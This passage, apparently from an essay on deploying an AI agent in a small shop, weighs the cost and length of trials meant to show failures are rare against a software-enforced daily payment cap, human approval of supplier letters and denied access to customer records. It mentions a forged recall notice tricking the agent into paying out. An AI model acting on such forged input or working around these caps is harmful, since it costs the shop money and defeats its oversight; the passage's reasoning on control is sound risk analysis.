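The calculation assumes that the bounded agent never has a comparable failure. For refunds, the daily cap makes this plausible as long as staff notice a fault within a few days and don't work around the cap. The calculation also counts one loss of $200,000 as equal to ten losses of $20,000. A small shop that could not survive the larger loss should demand much stronger evidence than the break-even figure requires.

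A shop with ten times as many customers and the same savings per case would have ten times the monthly advantage and could finish in about five months.

The test is hardly practical for a shop of this size. The supplier would probably replace the model several times in four years, and each replacement would end the trial, because the evidence applies only to the version tested. Running the trial on real customers would also expose the shop to the failures it wanted to rule out. If the agent failed at exactly the break-even rate, the shop could expect three failures during the trial, costing $600,000. Simulated customers would be safer and faster, but somebody would have to write half a million realistic cases, including frauds that no one at the shop has thought of.

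The shop can reduce the cost of a failure much sooner than it can prove that failures are rare. If every payment had to pass through software that enforced the $20,000 daily cap, and staff stopped a fault within a day, the forged recall notice would cost $20,000 instead of $200,000. The trial would then take about five months. The cap would not cover a letter that committed the shop to a new supplier or an email that leaked its customer records, so the agent would still need a person's approval to send such a letter and would still have to be denied access to the records.
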